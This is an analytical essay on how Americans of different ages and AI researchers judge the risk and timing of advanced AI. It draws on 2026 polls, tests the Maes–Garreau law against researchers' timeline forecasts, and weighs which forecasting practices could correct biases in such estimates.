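Bostrom's model implies that, other things equal, an 80-year-old should accept more risk from AI than a 25-year-old. Few people have done that calculation, but older Americans do worry less than younger ones about AI ending humanity. The details of the polls fit poorly with the explanation that older people worry less because they have fewer years left. Remaining lifetime also does little to explain why so few people of any age treat AI as a political priority.

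### Concern without priority

In The Argument's mid-2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% called human extinction from AI likely and 6% named AI among their top two issues. Only about 2% did both, since a quarter of voters called extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. AI was therefore a top issue for about 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely (2 of 27) and about 5% of everyone else (4 of 73), a difference that could be due to rounding. Thinking that AI will probably wipe out humanity seems to have almost no bearing on whether a voter prioritizes it. Most voters who did prioritize AI did not think extinction likely, so they presumably had other problems in mind, such as jobs.

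Later polls give no sign that people have made AI a priority to match their concern about it. In a July survey for the news site Puck (2026), 2% chose AI as the most important issue facing the country and another 2% chose it second, while 45% put the cost of living first or second. After the November midterm elections, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked what had driven people's votes. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that AI came last, at 1%.

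EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes an October AP-NORC survey in which 35% of respondents named AI among the most important issues for their vote. But they could name many issues, and 85% named the economy.

| Poll | What it asked for | Share naming AI |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Two top issues | 6% |
| Puck, July 2026 | First and second most important issues | 4% |
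| AP-NORC in EconoTimes, October 2026 | Any number of important issues | 35% |
| Cygnal in Mills, November 2026 | What drove the person's vote | 1% |

The questions differ too much for these numbers to form a trend. Like Coleman and colleagues' ranking, though, they show that people call many things important when they don't have to choose among them.

Concern has probably grown. In April 2023, a YouGov poll found that 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. In September 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Some of that difference must come from the wording, since a potential threat to survival is less extreme than the end of the human race. Quinnipiac also polled soon after warnings about rogue AI agents,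 which may have raised concern. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* provides a safer comparison. Since 2023, the share concerned about AI causing the end of humanity has risen from 42% to 61% among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives (45% and 44%). These figures don't measure how many people expect a catastrophe, since people can be concerned about an event they think very unlikely.

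Votes are an imperfect measure of priority. In a July survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. Someone who thinks both parties are equally bad on AI has no reason to let it decide their vote, even if they would pay more tax to make AI safer. For this reason, Cygnal's 1% probably understates how much voters care about AI. When Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, people put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

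### What older and younger Americans expect

Two 2026 surveys break down expectations about AI by age. *Artificial Intelligence* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports a June and July survey of 1,320 adults about AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February Pew survey of 5,119 adults about the next 20 years. The table shows the share expecting a negative impact, with the share unsure in brackets.

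| Age | On the US, 10 years (Annenberg) | On society, 20 years (Pew) | On them personally, 20 years (Pew) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 47% (9%) | 48% (8%) | 37% (12%) |
| 30–49 | 42% (6%) | 39% (12%) | 30% (17%) |
| 50–64 | 40% (7%) | 38% (12%) | 28% (19%) |
| 65 and over | 30% (12%) | 35% (21%) | 28% (29%) |

The youngest adults are the most pessimistic in every column, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Annenberg surveyed only 213 people under 30 and 289 aged 65 or over, so its 17-point gap could plausibly be anything from about 6 to 28 points.

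Part of the gap in the Pew survey comes from older people declining to guess. Among those who gave an opinion, 52% of the youngest group and 44% of the oldest expected AI to be bad for society. The shares who expected it to be bad for them personally were nearly the same, at 42% and 39%. Leaving out unsure respondents does not shrink the Annenberg gap, so uncertainty cannot be the whole explanation.

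People of different ages may also be thinking of different effects. In the Annenberg data, 69% of adults under 30 expected AI to be bad for jobs and 67% expected it to be bad for the environment, compared with 50% and 35% of those 65 and over. Older people were more hopeful about medical research, with 63% expecting a positive effect, compared with 43% of those under 30. A retired man with heart disease has no job to lose and could benefit from a new drug within a few years. His self-interest is related to his age because of his present circumstances rather than because of when he will die.

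The generations nearly agree on AI policy. Annenberg found that 74% of the youngest group and 70% of the oldest thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the Pew survey, 61% to 65% of each age group said AI was advancing too quickly. If older people had stopped caring about the future beyond their own lives, they might be expected to show less interest than younger people in slowing AI down.

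### Nuclear war, asteroids and the next ten years

The best evidence on how concern about extinction varies with age is still YouGov's April 2023 poll of 1,000 adult citizens. Neither 2026 survey gives age figures for extinction, and no breakdown newer than YouGov's seems to have been published. A survey of the audience at a 2026 Harvard event cannot show how the public's concern varies with age, because people who choose to attend may differ from the public in many other ways.

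In the 2023 poll, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. YouGov also asked about eight other possible causes of extinction. Younger and older adults were equally likely to be concerned about nuclear weapons and world war. But for asteroids, climate change, alien invasion, an act of God and a worldwide inability to have children, the age gap was about as large as for AI.

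Differences in remaining lifespan do not easily explain the age gaps for asteroid strikes and nuclear war. If people weighed dangers by the years they have left, the gap should be large for dangers spread over the next century and small for those concentrated in the next few years. Asteroid strikes and nuclear war could both happen in any year, yet the age gap was as large as the one for AI in one case and absent in the other.

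A defender of the lifetime explanation could reply that people do not see the two dangers this way. In April 2023, a year into the full-scale war in Ukraine, nuclear war may have seemed imminent, and asteroids and AI far off. If so, old and young people would have had nearly the same personal stake in nuclear war but very different stakes in asteroids and AI.

The poll's questions about timing make this reply less convincing. YouGov asked how likely humanity was to end within 10, 100, 1,000 and a million years. Thirty percent of adults under 30 thought it at least somewhat likely in the next decade, compared with 13% of those 65 and over, and the age differences were smaller for longer periods. Most people of 65 will live through the next ten years, so if older people were considering only their own lifetimes, that should have affected their answers about the next decade least. YouGov also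 asked about the likelihood of the event, which does not depend on how long anyone has left to live.

Older people seem less concerned partly because they think extinction is less likely to come soon. This belief could be a distortion, or it could reflect their experience of earlier alarms that came to nothing.

YouGov concluded that age must also affect concern directly, because the gap between younger and older people was larger for concern about extinction from any cause (62% and 29%) than for its perceived likelihood in the next decade (30% and 13%). The gap is larger in percentage points, but in both cases the younger group was a little more than twice as likely to give the alarming answer, so the comparison is weak evidence that anything besides belief is involved.

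The 2026 surveys don't support a lifetime limit either. The age gap was no larger for Pew's 20-year question than for Annenberg's ten-year question, although many 75-year-olds will die between 10 and 20 years from now. The gap was also smaller for effects on people personally than for effects on society. These comparisons are rough because the surveys used different wording and neither asked people how long they expected to live. They could miss a small effect of remaining lifetime.

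### Generation, politics and use of AI

The generation people belong to explains the result for nuclear weapons more easily than their remaining lifetime does. Everyone who was 65 or over in 2023 was born by 1958 and grew up during the Cold War, when families and schools discussed the danger of nuclear attack. Today's young adults learned about the danger of AI earlier in life than their grandparents did. Generation does not explain the results for asteroids and aliens. Perhaps younger people are readier to say they are concerned about any way the world might end, and the Cold War generation matches their level of concern only for war.

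Concern about AI also varies with politics. It has grown among liberals but not conservatives, and this cannot be due to a difference in remaining lifetimes. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Since younger Americans tend to be more liberal, politics may account for some of the difference between age groups.

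Age may not matter much. Demographic characteristics explained only 8% of the variation in people's overall concern about AI in a study by the research organization Clearer Thinking, and only being a woman and being spiritual had more than negligible predictive power. Political alignment had no significant effect, which is hard to reconcile with YouGov's figures. However, Clearer Thinking's respondents rated 16 different problems, and people may divide politically over extinction but not over privacy.

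AI use could also contribute to the age gap, because young people use AI more and trying it in 2023 may have made its dangers more believable. Among Pew's respondents, 66% of adults under 30 and 23% of those 65 and over used chatbots. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Users and non-users were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons, so users were not simply more anxious in general.

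By contrast, people who use AI less are now more pessimistic about its general impact. In the summer 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. Older people are less likely to use AI, which should make them more pessimistic than the young.

The size of this effect can be estimated by giving each age group the attitudes typical of its users and non-users:

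| | Never used AI | Light users | Heavy users | Predicted negative | Actual negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 15% | 48% | 37% | 38% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 34% | 45% | 21% | 42% | 30% |

The oldest group is 17 points less pessimistic than the youngest, although based on AI use alone, we would expect it to be about four points more pessimistic. At equal levels of use, the gap would therefore be about 21 points, assuming that use is related to pessimism in the same way at every age.

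People's attitudes toward AI may also influence whether they use it, rather than the other way around. Between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys, the share of people who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%, and non-users became more negative about AI while the public as a whole did not. Both changes would be expected if some people who disliked AI had stopped using it.

### Warnings about extinction and concrete messages

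Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the critics' claim that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. In three experiments with over 10,000 people, such warnings did not reduce concern about present harms. Like the surveys of climate worry during COVID-19, this result counts against the idea that people have a finite pool of worry.

People could still give present harms lower priority, though, even if they worried about them no less, as with climate change during the pandemic. To find out whether warnings about extinction lower that priority, researchers would have to make people divide money or time between the two kinds of risk.

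A paper from the Seismic Foundation argues for describing AI's dangers in concrete terms. Its authors work in advocacy, so they have practical reasons to care about what persuades people, but also a stake in the idea that better messages would work. The experiment on satellite security gives their argument some support, since writing a story about one's own life being disrupted changed attitudes towards an unfamiliar danger. Attempts to make climate change feel close were far less successful.

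Even a concrete message that works may raise the priority of AI risks other than catastrophe. In the Annenberg data, 61% of Americans expected AI to be bad for children's safety online and 58% expected it to be bad for jobs. A campaign could easily build on these fears and win age limits for chatbots or help for laid-off workers, but neither would do much to prevent a catastrophe.

### Why AI ranks low

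Lakshya Jain, director of political data at The Argument, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued in a discussion of its poll that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. They pointed out that voters oppose banning automation in most industries but make an exception for software engineering and manufacturing, where workers are already the most exposed to AI. This claim about psychological distance is plausible. But most voters are neither programmers nor factory workers, so they may have made the exception because they had heard about those industries in the news, not because AI had affected them personally.

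Jain also compared AI with abortion, where polls did not show how angry voters would be until the Supreme Court had overturned *Roe v. Wade*. Job losses could change opinion in the same way, but extinction would leave nobody to change their mind, so only a smaller disaster could serve as a warning.

Data centers are the best example of voters acting on something nearby. Mills notes that the side opposing them won 40 of 41 local ballot contests in November 2026. The share of Americans opposed to new data centers in their area had risen from 49% in Annenberg's spring survey to 61% in the summer, but the share who expected AI to harm the country had not. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) judged that AI seemed to have decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures.

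Votes against data centers fit the idea that people act on what is close to them, but they fit equally well with the idea that people act when they can do something. A data center is near people's homes, and a ballot measure also gives them a direct way to stop it. Many who voted against one may have been thinking of electricity bills or noise rather than AI. Voters in Ohio have no similar way to stop a company from training a dangerous model.

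Other evidence also suggests that people feel powerless. Coleman and colleagues' respondents thought typical citizens had much less ability than governments to reduce the risk of extinction. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, said voters were angry less about anything specific AI was doing than about a world that seemed to be moving faster and slipping out of their control. Referendums on something remote, such as mandatory safety tests for the most powerful models, would help show whether distance or powerlessness holds people back. If people turned out for those as they did for data centers, distance could hardly be the explanation.

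The idea that people believe someone else will deal with the problem is a much weaker explanation. Only 24% of Americans have at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll. An October Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), found that most voters think neither the administration nor Congress takes the risks seriously enough. If anything, people who distrust everyone in charge have more reason to feel that nothing can be done.

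Many people may also hold their views about extinction too loosely for those views to affect their priorities. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 43% said they were concerned about the end of the human race, but 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. Anyone worried that nuclear weapons will end the human race should also be worried about its end. YouGov attributes the inconsistency to the mention of a specific cause. One in ten people were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes, including aliens. Some of the voters who told The Argument that extinction was likely may have meant only that they could imagine it.

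However, when Annenberg asked the same people about AI's impact on the country twice, about four months apart, their answers correlated at 0.64, which indicates that people hold real opinions but that these are far from fixed. Answers about extinction may be less stable, since most people have had less occasion to think about it. Jerusalem Demsas, The Argument's editor, said that public opinion on AI is still forming and that nothing about it is stable.

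The simplest explanation is that most people have more urgent problems. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. On Puck's list, crime came first or second for 8% of respondents, and education and drug abuse for 2% each. These problems affect people's own streets, schools and families, yet they rank about as low as AI. Closeness alone does not make an issue a priority when people are worried about money.

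Competition from other problems would also explain why people support AI safety when it seems to cost them nothing. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% favored making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, but the companies would bear the obvious costs. Pollsters could test priority better by asking how much more people would pay for electricity, medicine or software to have those standards, and whether they would still pay if the same money could lower their grocery bills.

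That question would be most useful if the researchers also asked people when they expected a catastrophe and whether they thought anyone could prevent it. If distance in time lowers priority, people who expect a catastrophe within ten years should offer more money than people with similar incomes who expect one in fifty years and consider it equally preventable.

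## Whether experts' AI dates follow their own lifespans

An AI timeline is an expert's estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Experts' timelines for AI that matches or surpasses humans differ by decades, and one suggested reason is that their own lifespans partly influence their estimates. According to the Maes–Garreau law, people who look forward to a technology tend to expect it within their own lifetimes, often just before they would otherwise die. If AI experts with the same evidence did this, their timelines would be distorted. The evidence on the law gives it little support, but most of that evidence is poor. The law is also becoming harder to test, because many experts now expect very capable AI so soon that almost anyone would live to see it.

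### Where the law came from

Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, proposed the Maes–Garreau law in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a 2007 essay on his blog, The Technium. He defined a person's Maes–Garreau point as the latest date a prediction could come true while they were still alive, roughly a year before their expected death. The law states that most favorable predictions about future technology will fall before that point.

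The idea goes back to Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab. Some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by uploading, or copying their minds into computers. For a 1993 talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", she collected as many public predictions of uploading as she could find and compared the dates with the years the predictors would turn 70. Her colleague Rodney Brooks later wrote that the two matched for every predictor. Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data, so nobody can check how many people she counted or how close the matches were. The journalist Joel Garreau later noticed the same hope in predictions about other technologies.

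Kelly's law is weaker than what Maes reportedly found. If a 30-year-old predicts uploading within five years, her prediction fits the law but not Maes's pattern, because her date comes 35 years before she turns 70. Kelly also collected predictions of the singularity, the moment when superhuman AI would make the future impossible to foresee. He assumed that everyone would live to 100, which few people do. Even so, only about half of the dates fell within the predictor's lifetime, while his law says that most should.

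Kelly suggested that the law may also arise because people find it hard to picture a world they will not live in, and so place whatever they can picture before their own deaths. If so, they should do this with events they dread as well as those they hope for.

### Comparing predictions with ages

Maes's stricter pattern is easy to turn into a test. Suppose everyone expects to die at 80 and predicts AI for the year before. A 40-year-old will forecast AI in 39 years and a 41-year-old in 38. In general:

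forecast delay = 79 − age

If experts' AI dates follow their own lifespans, and everyone is assumed to live to the same age, each extra year of age should shorten the predicted wait for AI by one year. With real life tables, the figure is about 0.8 years, because people who reach 80 can expect to live to almost 90. If lifespans make no difference to forecasts, the wait should not vary with age, unless older people differ in some other way.

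Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, applied a test of this kind to predictions published since 1950. Of the 257 predictions in their database, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. In a first count, Sotala assumed people live to 80 and classified 65 of these dates. Thirty-one fell before the predictor's expected death and 34 after it. But he included people of unknown age only if their dates were so late that they would obviously be dead by then. This could add only to the second group, so the count probably understates how many people expected to see human-level AI.

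Sotala then took a smaller set, with one prediction per person, and plotted it against age. Six of the 37 dates were within five years of the predictor's expected death. The published paper gives 12 of 55, or 22%. If dates fell evenly across the thirty years on either side of expected death, about 17% would land in that window, so neither count shows much clustering. The 37 dates bunch slightly near the end of life, with nine in the ten years up to expected death, three in the ten years before that and five in the ten years afterwards. With so few predictions, chance could easily produce that difference.

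*The Maes-Garreau Law*, a later analysis by AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, reports a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted delay in a version of the same data, so older people expected AI very slightly sooner. Suppose, for illustration, that the predictors' ages have a standard deviation of 12 years and other influences scatter their forecasts by 30 years. The correlation would be about −0.37 if everybody followed the strict pattern and about −0.19 if half of them did. With 55 predictions, a measured correlation of −0.017 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.28 to 0.25. Under these assumptions, the result would count against everybody following the pattern, but it would be consistent with half of them following it.

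Armstrong and Sotala found more support for a rival idea, that people always predict AI is about 20 years away. Thirty-four percent of expert predictions and 39% of non-expert predictions were for a date 16 to 25 years ahead. One explanation is that such a date is close enough to make a researcher's work seem relevant but too distant to embarrass them during their career. If people of every age say "20 years", their age will not correlate with how far away they think AI is, which matches what AI Impacts found.

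The data have other weaknesses. People are more likely to publish a prediction if they think AI is coming soon, so the database doesn't represent experts in general. Armstrong also had to reduce vague statements to single years, for example by taking the midpoint of a range.

The result also depends on the assumed age at death. Maes used 70, Sotala 80 and Kelly 100. An enthusiast aged 60 in 2012 who expected to live to 100 and predicted AI for 2051 would fit the strict pattern, but Sotala's method would record him as expecting AI 19 years after his death. People who hope that technology will save them are probably the most likely to expect long lives.

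AI Impacts points out that the Maes-Garreau law might still hold for technologies that would directly save a person from death, such as uploading. Human-level AI is not obviously one of these. This is a fair defense of Maes, whose own data concerned uploading. It may be a weaker defense of the law against the results on AI, because someone who expects human-level AI to lead quickly to superintelligence and a cure for ageing has nearly the same motive to want it soon. Other people dread AI and may prefer to believe it will arrive after they are dead. If a database includes both hopeful and fearful predictors, their biases could cancel out and leave a correlation near zero.

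### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys avoid some of these problems because they also reach people who would never have published a date. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that, by 2047, machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

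Grace and colleagues do not analyze age, but they found that years in the field and number of citations had no significant effect on the dates. If dates strictly followed lifespans, and years in the field stood in for age, a researcher with 25 years' experience would forecast AI 20 years sooner than one with five. That difference would be very large, since the overall forecast was only 24 years away. However, half of the respondents had spent five years or less in their main area, so the comparison includes few veterans. The group's first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), also grouped researchers by years since starting a PhD rather than by age.

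A better test is to ask the same people twice. Their expected year of death barely changes in three years, so under the strict pattern their predicted date for AI should barely change either. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares the answers of 49 researchers who received the same form of the question in 2016 and 2019. Their date for a 50% chance of human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076. Although they were three years older, the expected wait had grown from 46 years to 57. The sample is small and the definition of the milestone changed slightly between the surveys, but the researchers' lifespans cannot explain this shift.

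The dates in AI Impacts' surveys also moved quickly, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a little over a year later. The 2023 survey covered more conferences and journals, but researchers from the two conferences used in 2022 gave very similar answers to everyone else. Changes in researchers' life expectancy can't explain a 13-year shift in so short a time. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the surveys, and researchers probably changed their minds because of what these models could do.

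The wording of a question can change experts' dates by more than their lifespans plausibly could. Grace and colleagues asked half of the researchers how many years it would take for AI to have a 50% chance of reaching the milestone. They asked the other half how likely AI was to reach it within 10, 20 and 40 years, and worked out the 50% date from those answers. The first method gave 17 years and the second 34. *Forecasting AI Progress* found a similar effect in the 2019 survey, where forecasts were 57% shorter when people named a year.

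Suppose a 55-year-old expects to live to 82. If she answers the first version with 17 years, her predicted date for AI falls when she is 72, and she will seem to follow Kelly's law. If she answers the second version with the equivalent of 34 years, the date falls seven years after her expected death. She could give either answer without thinking about her own death.

Another difference in wording moved the date by almost 70 years. Some researchers were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. The two milestones sound almost the same, but the question about occupations also came after several others about particular jobs. Most researchers could expect to live until the earlier date but not the later one, so a study that mixed answers to the two questions could find almost any relationship between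 forecasts and lifespan.

### Why short timelines weaken the test

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives more recent dates from a panel questioned in April and May 2026. The panel included AI experts and superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting world events. They estimated when a commercial AI system would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor.

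The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

These years assume that the milestone is reached this century, so they are earlier than the dates by which the panel thinks it more likely than not. For an overall chance of 50%, the conditional chance has to reach 62.5% (0.5/0.8). If the probability rises evenly between the experts' 2050 and 2065, it reaches that level in about 2057. A 50-year-old expert who shared these views and expected to live to 82 would expect to die in 2058, so her date would seem to follow the Maes–Garreau law even though the match was a coincidence.

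Other forecasters expect AI much sooner. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected human-level AI by 2030 and 90% by 2040. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median of 2030 for people who made forecasts in 2025. The table shows who would live to see AI on different dates if everyone died at 80, though the forecasts use different milestones.

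| Forecast | Source | Years from 2026 | Who would live to see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Forecasters described by Epoch AI | 4 | Anyone under 76 |
| 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 24 | Anyone under 56 |
| 2116 | Grace and colleagues, all occupations | 90 | Nobody old enough to be an expert |

A forecast of 2030 satisfies Kelly's law for nearly every working researcher, whether they reached it by wishful thinking or by studying trends. It doesn't fit the stricter pattern, in which AI arrives just before the forecaster's death, for anyone young. A 30-year-old would have to say 2075 to fit that pattern. But a forecast of 2030 does little to show that she is free of wishful thinking, because someone who hopes AI will save her life has no reason to want it at the last minute.

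Maes's pattern makes more sense if hope affects only people whose unbiased estimate falls after their own death. A man who expects to die in 2040 and whose evidence points to 2055 might persuade himself that 2039 is realistic. If the evidence pointed to 2032, he would have no need to. As timelines shorten, fewer people have evidence pointing to a date after their death, and most of those who do are old. Researchers looking for the bias today should therefore compare people in their seventies with younger colleagues who have seen the same evidence. A correlation across all ages could miss the bias, because most of the sample would have no reason to shift their dates.

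### Other influences on experts' dates

Experts' timelines could be biased for reasons unrelated to their own lifespans. People who believe AI is coming soon are more likely to make a career of it, so specialists' answers partly reflect who chose the field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups in the early 2010s when there would be a 50% chance of human-level AI. The median answer was 2040 among people who attended conferences on artificial general intelligence and 2050 among the most-cited AI researchers. This kind of selection could make a whole group's dates too early without making older members' dates any earlier than younger members'.

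AI Impacts has tried to limit another kind of selection, in who responds to its survey. Its *FAQ* on methods says that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and that it paid respondents. These steps make it less likely that people with strong views about AI risk dominated the sample, but they can't correct for selection in who becomes an AI researcher.

Commercial interest may also influence the dates, because companies raising money to build powerful AI benefit if investors expect it soon. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist*'s suggestion that people may make some of the grandest claims "with at least one eye on marketing". *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel fell far short of what the leaders of AI companies were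 saying about superintelligence. The leaders may have been exaggerating, but they may also have seen unreleased systems that the panel had not.

Anthropic's survey of its own staff raises the same problem. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of responding staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. PyTorchKR's Korean-language summary (2026) gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 US adults.

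Remaining lifetime can explain very little of this gap, because the survey took place in August 2026 and nearly everyone in both groups can expect to be alive in 2030. According to the same summary, the two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do. Staff have a financial interest in their employer's success, and people who expected rapid progress may have been more likely to apply for jobs there. Staff may also have learned from their work. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of US adults said it cuts the time a task takes to a quarter or less. The survey does not show how much each of these influences matters.

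The staff don't seem to be describing a future in which everything goes well. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Someone who was only promoting AI, or hoping for it, might have played down the lost jobs.

The hope that AI will extend life is harder to detect, because few surveys ask about it. AI Impacts suggested checking indirectly whether people who think human-level AI will be good for society also expect it sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's results fit this pattern across its three groups. Superforecasters were the most positive about AI's effect on the United States over 20 years (70%, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public). They also gave the earliest date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success (2028, compared with 2030 for experts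 and 2037 for the public). But three groups are too few to establish a correlation, and they differ in what they know about AI as well as in what they want from it.

Hope alone is unlikely to explain the very short timelines of the forecasters described by Epoch AI, because three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. But someone can fear a technology and still hope it will cure them, so hope may still have influenced their forecasts.

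### Experts' dates and their priorities

An expert who expects powerful AI in five years might give its dangers higher priority than one who expects it in 50, because there is less time to prepare. No published survey seems to have compared individual experts' dates with both their priorities and their expected lifespans. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked 111 AI professionals when they wanted artificial general intelligence to be built. Safety researchers mostly answered "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry were more divided. These answers are wishes rather than forecasts, and only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers.

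AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) suggests that experts, like the public, can call a danger very important without putting it first. Seventy percent of researchers said that society should prioritize AI safety research more than it does, but they were not asked what should receive less. Fifty-four percent said that the danger of a highly capable AI pursuing the goal it was given instead of what people actually wanted was a very important problem or among the most important in the field. Yet only 31% thought this problem more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, and 30% thought it less valuable.

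The survey also suggests that older researchers may be less worried about extreme harm from AI. Of all respondents, 58% gave at least a 5% chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI on humanity would be extremely bad, such as extinction, compared with 48% of those with 20 or more years in their current field. The gap is smaller for researchers who had started a PhD by 2003, at 55%. Perhaps veterans remember earlier alarms, or perhaps younger researchers entered the field when its dangers were already a common topic. A short remaining lifetime is a poor explanation, because respondents were told to assume that human-level AI would exist and were asked about its effect on humanity, not on themselves. Later timelines are also a poor explanation, because years in the field had no significant effect on the dates researchers gave.

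## What forecasting practice can and cannot correct

Forecasting can correct beliefs about whether and when a catastrophe will happen, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. It can't settle how much a death in 2060 should matter, which depends on contested values, and it can't keep people thinking about 2060 after they have made a forecast. It therefore helps with people who discount a danger because they think it is far off or doubt it will happen. It does little for someone who accepts the odds but sets the danger aside because he expects to be dead by then.

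Even skilled forecasters don't set priorities by probability alone. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chances of various disasters. In a summary written with the institute, Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and AI a 2.1% chance. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Yet superforecasters gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for preventing existential risks. They may have thought AI was more neglected, since they gave more to nuclear risk than to AI when, after the tournament, they divided $50 billion in an imaginary world with no existing spending. They also thought AI was more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Both reasons are sensible,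 but readers couldn't infer either from the catastrophe estimates alone.

### Five practices and the errors they address

Asking for probabilities by several fixed dates, such as 2036, 2056 and 2076, stops people from confusing whether something will happen with whether they will live to see it. The phrase "in your lifetime" covers a much longer period for a student of 20 than for a man of 80.

Starting from a base rate, or how often similar events have happened before, helps people whose sense of danger rises and falls with the news. It can also show whether an older person is right to be skeptical because earlier alarms came to nothing. But the rate depends on which events count as similar. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would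 become declared nuclear powers. In five of the 42 cases they chose (12%), the country did so within 25 years. If they had included every country, even Iceland and Fiji, the rate would have been just over 1%. Human extinction has no useful base rate, because nobody would be left to record a case.

When a danger seems unreal, breaking the question into steps helps by replacing a general impression with narrower judgments. Hadshar quotes an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about AI systems that can plan and act strategically. He gave a 65% chance that building them will be possible and affordable by 2070, and an 80% chance that there will then be strong incentives to do so. He gave a 40% chance that safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and a 65% chance that some will then seek power in very harmful ways. Multiplying the four gives about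 14%. None of the steps depends on the forecaster's age or health, so anyone who lowered their estimate after a bad diagnosis would struggle to say which step had changed. Using too many steps can mislead, though, because ten steps at 80% each give only 11%, and the forecaster may have overlooked other ways for the event to happen.

Pooling forecasts removes errors that differ from person to person. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance of some event, but young people say 30% and old people say 10%. A panel with equal numbers of each averages 20%, while a panel of nine young people and one old person averages 28%. Pooling can therefore correct an age bias only if the panel includes people of different ages. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that taking the median forecast in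 the 2022 tournament improved on individual performance by about one standard deviation.

Scoring forecasts discourages people from saying what they hope will happen or what will impress investors. The best-known method, the Brier score, is (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The table shows the score a woman can expect from each of three forecasts if she believes an event has a 20% chance of happening.

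| Her answer | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Score she should expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.0025 | 0.18 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

A scoring rule is called proper if a forecaster can expect the best score by giving her real estimate. Such a rule rewards honesty about probabilities, but the score doesn't depend on what the forecaster cares about, so someone indifferent to everything after his own death could still earn an excellent score on questions about 2060.

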